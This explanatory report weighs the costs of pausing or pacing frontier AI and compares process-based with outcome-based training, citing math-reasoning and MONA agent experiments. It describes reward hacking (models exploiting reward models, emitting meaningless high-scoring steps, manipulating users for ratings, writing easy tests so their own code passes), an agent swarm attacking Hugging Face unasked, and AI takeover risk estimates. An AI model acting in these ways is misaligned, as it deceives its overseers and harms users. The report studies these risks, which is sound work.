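# The costs of slowing frontier AI or training it on process instead of outcomes

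## What developers are asked to do, and what counts as a cost

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of some of these companies have asked developers to do two costly things. The first is to stop or slow making models more capable. The second is to train models on how they do a task instead of on the result. The people asking for this want to lower the chance that people lose control of AI systems, or that someone uses one to cause a disaster.

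People disagree about how much would be lost if developers did what they are asked. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. For anyone who believes that, a lost year is serious, even if, like Amodei, they want to slow down. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people count different losses and make different assumptions about what would happen without the requests.

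### Compute, training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn the text it receives into the text it produces. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used for the arithmetic. Engineers train a model by running it on data and having computers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the output. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its basic abilities and is the longest and most expensive, as UA.News explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Later stages often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Inference, which customers pay for, means running the finished model to answer questions or do work for users. Scaling means making models more capable by using more compute, data and training. Since training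 and inference can share chips, a developer that stops training can use the freed compute to serve customers, which offsets part of the cost of stopping.

### Requests to pause or to pace

The best-known early request is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop immediately, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. A pause in this sense is a halt to training or improving frontier models for a stated time or until some condition is met. The Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market. The signatories expected society to keep benefiting from those systems. *FLI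 open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints their closing hope for "a long AI summer" in which society enjoys what it has and adapts to it.

Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of models that could. By September 2026 he had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei now believes that if developers spent "an extra year or two" on alignment (getting models to behave as their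 makers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

An Anthropic co-founder has proposed "pacing", which means slowing the growth of frontier capability without halting it. His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether the companies keep their promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, with China in mind, he also insists that no slowdown may let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

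The essay gave no numbers for the pace. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for American legislation, gave some. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a markedly more capable model to improve the next generation. The article also says he wants the authorities to be able to block the training or release of a model that falls short of the safety standard for its capability level. Anthropic itself is trying a 14-day wait, which may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

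Some critics think this asks almost nothing of developers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, an assumption he considers optimistic. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objects instead that the word "pacing" is vague and could cover many measures. Nobody can estimate the cost of pacing until someone specifies which measure they mean.

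*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the fullest set of options so far, with four for the American government. The government would begin with the simplest and move towards those that work better but need more preparation, using either the second or the third but not both.

The government could pause frontier training by requiring companies to devote all their compute to inference for outside customers. Any chip without a customer would sit idle. Companies could still sell their existing models and work on making them cheaper to run. The group sees this as a stopgap with a loophole, since companies might generate training data early and save it for later.

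**Minimum shares of compute.** Some training continues under this proposal. Companies would give, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so auditors would instead check whether the company publishes the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that included capability work in that share would be giving it away to its competitors. The group still expects some capability gains from the safety share, and in its projections it counts them as equivalent to another 5 per cent of compute for capability work. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data, because otherwise the compute used to serve customers would help improve the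 next model.

**A lag on the models used for research.** Developers increasingly use AI to do AI research. Under this option, they could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months ago or earlier for that work. Amodei's lag of 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's lag of 14 days are much shorter versions of the same rule. Customers would probably get a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it. The rule would have the most effect if using AI for AI research greatly speeds up progress, so someone who doubts that it will should expect the rule's costs to be small.

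**A monthly risk limit.** Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, and the government would keep that chance below a threshold such as 1 per cent a month. In AI Futures Project's supporting example, going from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could lower that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 1 per cent limit gives roughly that result. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months, and with a 1 per cent risk in each, the chance of getting through them all is 0.99 to the power of 54, or about 58 per cent, so the total risk is about 42 per cent. Regulation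 would presumably also lengthen the 18 months, so the monthly risk would have to be lower to give the same total. The group admits that even 1 per cent is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The four options also differ in when the delay comes. Under fixed compute shares, most of the extra time comes early, while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have it late, when haste is more dangerous and more capable models can help with the safety work. Its members are confident that aggressive pacing is right from roughly the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. Their median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start today.

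### Training on process or on outcomes

The other request concerns the score that reinforcement learning uses. Suppose a shop manager wants to reward a salesperson. With outcome-based supervision, she pays a bonus on the month's sales, however the salesperson made them. With process-based supervision, she reads each sales pitch in advance and pays for the ones that look good to her. For a model, this means rewarding each step or plan according to how good an evaluator thinks it is, without checking the eventual result. A salesperson paid on sales can earn more by lying about the warranty if the lie works. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model similarly gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. If the manager pays for pitches instead, the lie earns money only if she likes the look of it. But a brilliant pitch that she does not understand also earns nothing, which is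 the source of process-based supervision's cost.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has connected the choice of training method with the question of slowing down. In his 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argued that openness about what AI systems can and cannot do reduces risk even if it attracts more investment. In the comments, he debated with a reader who wanted countries to outlaw advanced reinforcement learning. Christiano replied that anyone who cared only about safety could simply not build dangerous systems. He wrote that the main purpose of technical work is to reduce "how demanding the policy ask is", meaning how much people have to give up, how unstable the resulting arrangement is, and how much powerful AI the world can tolerate. On this view, a safer training method is worth the length of pause it makes unnecessary, and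 developers can partly substitute one for the other.

His example compares process-based training with imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy what a person or another system does. Christiano considers imitation about as safe but less efficient, so a developer relying on it would need a bigger model to reach the same performance. He prefers the smaller model with process-based training, because he wants as little as possible of what he calls black-box end-to-end optimisation, and because regulators could enforce a limit on model size more easily than a ban on reinforcement learning. He guessed that process-based training lowers the chance of a method being hopelessly uncompetitive by perhaps 30 per cent compared with imitation alone, and he expected that developers would eventually want to make some use of outcomes.

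The reader weakly disagreed. He thought changing the goal a model is trained to pursue was more likely to cause trouble than making a model trained to imitate larger. Neither man had measurements. Christiano said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that process-based training makes models of equal capability more likely to deceive the people who train them.

### Whose loss, and what kind

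A measure's forgone value is the benefits it prevents or postpones. These benefits would have gone to different groups of people, and a figure for one group often can't be used to estimate the loss to another.

During a slowdown, customers keep the models they have and go without the improvement until it arrives.

Developers lose revenue and may lose their lead, the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of its closest rival. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers also give up staff time. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

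Countries also risk losing their lead. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared the United States would lose its lead to China.

Slowing AI could also harm future patients by delaying cures, and that harm wouldn't appear in any company's accounts. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

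Some of these losses are real and some are transfers. Suppose a company postpones a model and a customer takes a $1,000-a-month contract to a rival whose model is nearly as good. The rival gains the revenue that the first company loses, so society loses only the small difference in quality, plus any trouble the customer has in switching. But if an engineer spends a month on security instead of on a better model, no rival gains that month, so the loss is real. Treating developers' total lost revenue as the cost of a pause would therefore overstate the loss to society, and it would also leave out the losses to patients.

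The costs also depend greatly on whether one developer acts or all of them do. A company that waits alone may lose heavily, but its customers hardly suffer because they can go elsewhere. If every company waits, none falls behind or loses customers to a rival, but customers have nowhere better to go. An estimate made for one case can't simply be applied to the other, because a developer's loss is likely to be highest when the loss to customers is lowest.

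The same holds between countries. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. It concludes that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, and years or even decades by agreement with other countries. A participant in the 2023 thread saw less room for delay, arguing that even a small country that went ahead alone could become the world's foremost economic power within ten years. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would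 no longer apply to such a pause, though his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, still would.

Finally, a delay can cause temporary losses, permanent ones, or both. If a treatment arrives a year late, most of the people who need it will still get it, but the loss is permanent for patients who die during that year. How long the loss lasts also depends on whether developers catch up afterwards. If a six-month pause delays one model but the next comes out on its original date, the loss ends with that release. If every later model is also six months late, customers keep losing something for as long as models keep improving. Anthropic's delay falls somewhere between these two cases because the company has continued smaller-scale research, which makes up for part of the lost time.

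### The baseline path

Each of these costs is the difference between what happens under a measure and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, which is called the baseline path.

In an invented example, a new model would be worth $100 million a month more to customers than their current one, and a safety rule keeps the new model from them until month 18.

- If the model would otherwise have come out in month 12, customers lose six months of it, or $600 million.
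- If a shortage of data centres would have held it up until month 16 anyway, the same rule costs them $200 million.
- If the developer would have released it in month 12, had a serious accident in month 13 and withdrawn it for a year, customers would have had one month's use by month 25. With the rule, provided the developer uses the extra time to prevent the accident, they have seven. The rule is then worth $600 million to them.

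All three cases have counterparts in the real argument. People who find the costs large usually assume that recent progress will continue at the same pace. But in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expected the growth of compute to slow even without a rule, because investors are unsure of their returns and bigger projects take longer to build. IFP says disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash and badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. An orderly slowdown looks less costly when compared with a baseline that includes such bans. AI Futures Project runs its projections against two baselines because two of its forecasters expect different rates of progress.

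The cost of a pause is hard to verify even after the pause has happened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The author believes that Anthropic did delay something, because it mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic measured the six weeks itself, against its own plan, so an outsider estimating their cost has to take both the measurement and the plan on trust.

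## Experiments that reward reasoning steps instead of final answers

Most experiments comparing the two kinds of training use mathematics, because a computer can check the final answer and a competent person can judge each line of the working. Researchers can train one model on answers and another on steps, then give both the same test. If the model trained on steps scores lower, the difference is one disadvantage of process-based supervision on that task. The other is the expense of labelling the steps.

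### School mathematics in 2022

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They counted wrong final answers and, separately, right answers reached through wrong reasoning. Human raters checked 200 solutions from each model for the second kind of error. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. A model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer.

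The outcome-based version attempted the training problems, and training reinforced the attempts that ended in the right number. The other version learned to imitate solutions written by people. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process-based, but others, such as Christiano, treat it as a separate method.

In the test, each version made 96 attempts at every problem. The researchers then took the most common answer or used a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, to select one. An outcome reward model is trained on whether the final answer was right, while a process reward model is trained on labels for individual steps. People made the step labels by comparing each solution with a correct one and marking the first major mistake. They labelled 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions.

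| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
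| Human solutions, then RL with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then RL with a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two versions got almost the same share of answers right. The outcome-based one needed far less labelling, with one to four tokens (pieces of words) per question instead of the hundreds in a full human solution, but its reasoning was worse. The exact rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Counting only mistakes that both raters saw lowers the rates to 7.9 per cent for the outcome-based version and 4.8 per cent for the other. Counting mistakes that either rater saw raises them to 31.7 and 18.0 per cent.

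The last two rows are the cleanest test of step labels, since both models started from the same place and differed only in the reward model. Their results are nearly identical. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model's scores agreed with human labels on steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the correctness of the final answer only 77 per cent. In school mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so a model trained to predict whether the answer is correct learns to detect wrong steps. The researchers warned that this might not happen in other subjects.

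Sound reasoning also helped customers who care only about answers, because it made the models better at declining questions they would have got wrong. When a model trained on human solutions skipped the 30 per cent of questions on which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell about fivefold, from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent. Skipping the same share cut errors only about threefold for the model trained on final answers.

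### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

In May 2023 Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with many more labels and harder mathematics problems, taken from a collection called MATH. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports that people labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model. The team then generated many solutions to each test problem and had each reward model pick one. The process reward model picked a correct solution more often, succeeding on 78 per cent of problems in a representative part of the test, and its advantage grew as the number of solutions rose.

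An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. OpenAI described its result as a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, and said nobody knew how far it would carry over to other fields.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that process supervision gave an improvement of about 8 per cent over outcome supervision. A developer would need roughly eight times the training compute to get the same improvement by scaling. Training the reward model used only about 0.001 per cent of the compute for pretraining, so the main expense was labelling. If a label takes half a minute and the labeller earns $50 an hour, 800,000 labels take about 6,700 hours and cost about $330,000, far less than an eightfold increase in frontier training would cost. But if each label takes an expert ten minutes at $300 an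 hour, as it might in law or medicine, the same number costs $40 million.

The estimate applies to choosing among finished solutions, because the reward models in this comparison were not used to train the model that wrote those solutions. During training, a model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake.

### Labels without human labellers

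Human labels were too expensive for most researchers, who looked for ways to make them automatically. The method of Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, starts from problems with known answers and works as follows:

1. A model writes a solution, which software divides into steps.
2. A second model, the completer, receives the problem and the first step and finishes the solution eight times.
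3. Software compares the eight final answers with the correct one. The step's score is the share that are right, so six right answers out of eight give 0.75.
4. The completer does the same from the second step, the third and so on.
5. A reward model learns to predict these scores from the text alone.

If the scores run 0.88, 0.75 and then zero, the third step probably contains the mistake. Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule in their main experiments, counting a step as good if at least one completion reached the right answer. With four completions per step, the rule matched their hand labels on 86 per cent of 160 steps. It was less accurate with more completions, probably because a lucky completion sometimes recovers from a bad step.

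A solution of ten steps needs 80 completions, while outcome training needs one check of the answer. Completions from later steps are shorter. If all steps are equally long, a completion has between nine and zero steps left to write, or 4.5 on average, so the 80 completions contain 360 steps of text, 36 times as much as the solution itself. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, which would take about 35 million completions at ten steps each. They used a small model to write the completions, which reduced the computation, but they found that larger models produce better labels.

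The step scores improved results. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions to each MATH problem, an outcome reward model picked a correct one 40.4 per cent of the time and the process reward model 44.5 per cent. On the easier GSM8K, the rates were 91.8 and 93.2 per cent. The researchers also used each reward model to train a smaller model, Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6 per cent to 31.3 per cent with outcome rewards and to 33.0 per cent with step rewards.

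However, the two reward models did not use equal compute. The compute used by the completer to label one solution would have been enough to write and check about 36 more solutions for the outcome reward model, and the experiment doesn't show which use would have helped more. With only 10,000 training solutions, the process reward model was about four percentage points more accurate, so step scores make better use of a limited supply of solutions. This advantage matters more to a developer that has run out of good problems than to one that is short of compute.

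Wang and colleagues also got better results with their automatic labels than with OpenAI's human ones. This is weak evidence about the quality of human judgement, because their collection was four times as large and OpenAI's labellers had read solutions from a different model, GPT-4. Automatic labels also depend on a particular model, because they reflect what the completer can do. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that human labels cost more but do not tie the reward model to one model's behaviour.

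Other methods need less compute. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model to predict from unfinished solutions whether the final answer will be right. If the model's confidence falls sharply after a step, software marks that step as a mistake, without generating any completions. Other researchers arrange the completions in a branching tree so that solutions can share their early steps. The compute required still rises steeply as the tree grows, according to *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), and keeping the tree small makes the training data less varied.

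### Step scores that still reward outcomes

All these automatic methods score steps, but they do not give the protection that leads people to recommend process-based supervision. Safety depends on whether the evaluator judges the step itself or only its results, and splitting the reward into smaller pieces does not change what it judges. The methods work like a shop manager who pays for each sentence of a sales pitch according to how often customers buy after hearing it. A lie about the warranty would earn the highest bonus, because the manager could see that it sold the most.

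*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, makes the same distinction between a step's expected contribution to the final answer and its correctness. The two can differ even in honest work, since a logically correct step does not always make the right answer more likely. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, accept a step that is accurate, checkable and sensible even if it leads in the wrong direction. A completer would give that step a low score, but would give a high score to a careless step from which it could easily recover.

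Human labels can also depend on outcomes. Uesato and colleagues point out that people who rate steps may judge them by how they turned out. Their labellers were shown a correct solution and told to count a step as a major mistake if it had to be undone to reach the right answer. So even this experiment only approximates the supervision that safety researchers have in mind, in which an evaluator approves a step before anyone knows what it leads to.

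### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported results for R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, which it trained on outcomes rather than reasoning steps. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Software checked mathematical answers against an answer key and ran computer programs on test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It scored 50.0 per cent on competition programming, compared with 36.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which had the same pretraining but different later training. The two models scored almost the same on repairing real software, at 43.2 and 42.0 per cent.

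DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project but gave them up for three reasons. First, it found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it was hard to tell whether a step was correct, because models might label steps poorly and people could not label enough of them. Third, the model in training learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this took more compute and complicated the process. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning it judged their advantages small compared with the extra computation they required.

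*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that software usually divides a model's output into steps at line breaks. In computer code, a single line often means little without the lines around it, so scores for individual lines are noisy. Scoring whole functions avoids this but loses much of the detail that makes step scores attractive.

On the third reason, *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training a model against a process reward model. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model learned to write more and more thinking steps and to avoid steps that solved anything, since those could be wrong. With a different way of calculating the reward, it learned to write very few steps. In the extreme case it produced meaningless text with no solution, and the reward model scored this highly because it judged each step without accounting for the lack of any steps after it. The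 paper proposes basing a solution's credit on its worst step instead of the sum of all steps, and supplementing the step scores with a check of the final answer, which brings back an outcome reward.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by running fresh completions throughout training instead of using a reward model. R1-Zero's training used 10,400 rounds of 512 solutions, or about 5.3 million. Running 80 completions for each solution would mean some 430 million in total, many of them thousands of words long. A reward model takes much less compute to run but goes out of date as the model being trained improves. Wang and colleagues saw this on a small scale. After reinforcement learning, choosing solutions with their process reward model gave 41.1 per cent on MATH, slightly less than the 42.3 per cent from taking the most common answer.

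DeepSeek's verdict deserves some weight because the company wanted the best model it could get and had tried both methods at scale. But it gave no figures for the failed attempt and said the failure did not prove the approach unworkable. Its complaint about exploitation also applied to outcome reward models, which it also avoided for reasoning tasks. It relied instead on fixed rules that compared an answer with the correct one, and many kinds of work have no such rule. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 rounds of the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

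R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the later version, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable reasoning.

### Whether outcomes are harder to learn from

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome training does not need vastly more examples than training on steps, even though a verdict on every step seems to contain much more information than one verdict at the end. Their argument resembles working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only the totals, which is possible with enough receipts and enough overlap between them. Similarly, a learner can look for step rewards that add up to the totals it has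 seen, then continue as though it had received step rewards from the start.

The theorem limits how far a learner can misjudge the value of a new way of behaving. Leaving out a constant, the error is at most

H^1.5 × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts in the data, K the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ the chance that the limit fails. C, for coverage, is large if the new behaviour often involves actions in situations that are rare in the data. Earlier analyses of outcome feedback compared whole attempts, which can make C grow exponentially with task length. Jia and colleagues showed that it is enough to compare single steps, which learning from step rewards also requires.

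Despite this result, outcome training could need considerably more attempts than process training in practice. Under the formula, keeping the error the same on a task with ten times as many steps takes up to a thousand times as many attempts. This is an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave it to later work to find out whether outcome training really needs so many. The paper also acknowledges a difficulty with language models trained on single tokens. Each situation then includes all the text so far, so different attempts hardly ever share one. Coverage by step becomes as demanding as coverage by attempt, and the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for either kind of feedback.

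The proof also assumes that the final reward is the sum of the true step rewards, so both kinds of feedback measure the same thing at different levels of detail. The theorem doesn't cover cases where a step raises the final reward but a good evaluator would mark it down, such as a salesperson's lie that raises sales.

Jia and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring steps automatically. One rewards a step by the success rate after it, as Math-Shepherd does, and the other rewards the change in the success rate. Suppose one step lowers the chance of a right answer from 90 to 80 per cent, while another raises it from 10 to 30. The first method gives the harmful step 0.8 and the helpful one 0.3, while the second gives them −0.1 and +0.2. They proved that the second method leads to the same best behaviour as the original outcome reward, and that the first can train the wrong behaviour. Some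 of the disappointing results with step rewards may therefore come from how researchers calculated the scores.

### Reward models that reason before they score

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that ordinary process reward models typically failed to generalise to mathematics harder than the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, and did worse than general language models that were simply told to criticise each step.

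One response is to have the reward model write out its reasons before it labels a step correct or incorrect. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes one such model, GenPRM. The explanations let the model in training learn what was wrong as well as where, but they take more compute than producing only a number. If each explanation is as long as the step and both models are the same size, checking a solution takes about as much compute as writing another one. That is far less than the 36-fold compute that fresh completions require, though the developer still needs labels to train the reward model.

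PRO-Step rewards reasoning steps in models that look up documents while they reason. Its reward model scores each step on whether it follows logically and whether the retrieved text supports it. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step labels to laboratory protocols in biology.

Another response is to replace the reward model with a program wherever possible. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation declares what kind of result it will return, and software checks whether it did. Nobody has to label steps, and there is no learned reward model to exploit. But these checks work only for steps with a formal structure, and they can confirm that an operation returned a date but not that the date is correct. Developers who still depend on learned scores also still face the risk of exploitation. *VeriGate* (2026) says that process reward models make learning more efficient but warns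 against using them as the main reward, because models exploit their systematic errors.

### When step rewards pay, and where mathematics misleads

Step rewards usually cost extra when a computer can check results cheaply and reliably, as in mathematics with an answer key or programming with good tests. They can be worth the extra cost when suitable problems are scarce, when the reward model only has to choose among finished answers, or when customers need the reasoning as well as the answer. For example, a student gains little from a right answer with a wrong explanation.

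Rewarding reasoning steps might also help on problems that a model almost never solves, where outcome training has hardly any successes to reinforce. Only labels based on judgement can do this fully, because labels based on completions give every step a score of zero when every completion fails. Judgement labels become more expensive as the work gets more specialised. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a regulatory compliance assistant whose reasoning has 12 legal steps. Process supervision needs 12 judgements from an expert or a process reward model, while outcome supervision needs only one final verdict.

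The loss of performance is probably largest where results are easy to measure but nobody knows what good steps look like. Uesato and colleagues mention the layout of computer chips. A developer can measure a finished chip's area and power use and reward a model for improving them, but rewarding each step would take detailed expert knowledge of layout design. A better method that the experts did not understand would get no reward. DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained partly because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

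Experiments in mathematics show little of the conflict between rewarding steps and rewarding answers. Bad reasoning there usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding answers also improves the reasoning, and rewarding steps loses few right answers. In other domains, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a model may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. If process-based training stops the manipulation, the ratings will fall, and a developer who measures performance by ratings will record a loss even though the users are better off. A comparison outside mathematics therefore needs a measure of the result that the model cannot manipulate. Researchers have tried to provide one for longer tasks in experiments with MONA, a method for training agents without outcome rewards.

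## Experiments on agents trained without outcome rewards

Agents are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. They may work for hours on a task whose result can't be checked until much later, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem. Process-based supervision prevents some reward hacking in agents but also misses some good strategies, and whether it is a net loss depends on which effect is larger.

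### Tasks whose results arrive late

In a 2022 essay, Ought, a research non-profit, argued that process-based training could make AI more useful as well as safer. Outcome-based training needs many results. Developers can easily collect them for short tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading someone in a brief conversation. Results are hard or impossible to get for long-term questions, such as what a vaccine will do over several decades or whether a policy will work. A developer who relies on outcomes may therefore end up with AI that is much better at persuasion than at planning.

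Ought's solution is to break a long task into short ones that people can judge. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. A model could search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. People can judge each step without waiting to see whether anyone's health improves. Ought compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

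On tasks like these, process-based supervision could improve performance, because the alternative is to train on a poor substitute for the real result or not to train at all. But where a result is measurable, Ought conceded that developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve the final result. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced earlier systems made of separate, understandable parts because the end-to-end systems did much better on standard tests.

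One reader of the essay doubted that checking each part was the best use of people's limited time. This reader expected to find the failures of a system trained for a known result in a known setting easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. If so, people should spend their time specifying the desired outcome more carefully. Specifying the outcome works for a program that either runs or doesn't, but it helps little with a vaccine's effects in thirty years. Another reader saw a commercial advantage in separate parts, because the maker of a robot arm could combine general vision and movement networks and share the cost of training them with the makers of other products.

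### How MONA works

The essay contained no experiments, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into an algorithm and tested it in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it improves each action without regard to later rewards. Any foresight comes from an evaluator's judgment of how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task.

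Suppose an agent earns a reward r₁ for its first action, r₂ for its second and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the first action with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between zero and one that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces all the later rewards with the evaluator's approval of the first action, A₁, so the agent learns to maximise

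r₁ + A₁

The training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Software splits the attempt into single steps.
3. Each step receives its own immediate reward plus the evaluator's approval, which must not depend on what the step led to.
4. Training strengthens the steps that scored well, treating each one as if it were a complete task.

The agent can still learn from an immediate result, such as whether a program runs, but it gets no credit for an action that made a later result possible.

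How well such an agent does depends on its evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval equals the reward an ideal agent would go on to earn. If the evaluator is instead an imperfect expert who can predict how well she herself would do after each possible action, MONA does at least as well as she does, and therefore at least as well as a perfect imitation of her. For example, she might habitually choose an action that leads to a score of 6, even though she would predict a score of 8 for another action if asked. An imitator copies the habit, while MONA learns to take the better action. This supports Christiano's guess that process-based training is more competitive than imitation, but the proof assumes accurate predictions and perfect training.

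### Rewards and real performance in three tests

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem in ordinary language, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they would check a program. The agent's reward for the program depended mainly on how many of those tests the program passed. The researchers told the agent to act like a bad programmer because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it.

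A hypothetical example shows why the two methods give different results. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose the agent can write either easy or thorough tests, that either set would be correct and earn 0.1, and that its program would pass all the easy tests but only 70 per cent of the thorough ones. If we ignore discounting and the penalty for long programs, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the easy tests with 1.1 and the thorough ones with 0.8, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits either set with 0.1, so the agent has no reason to make its tests easier.

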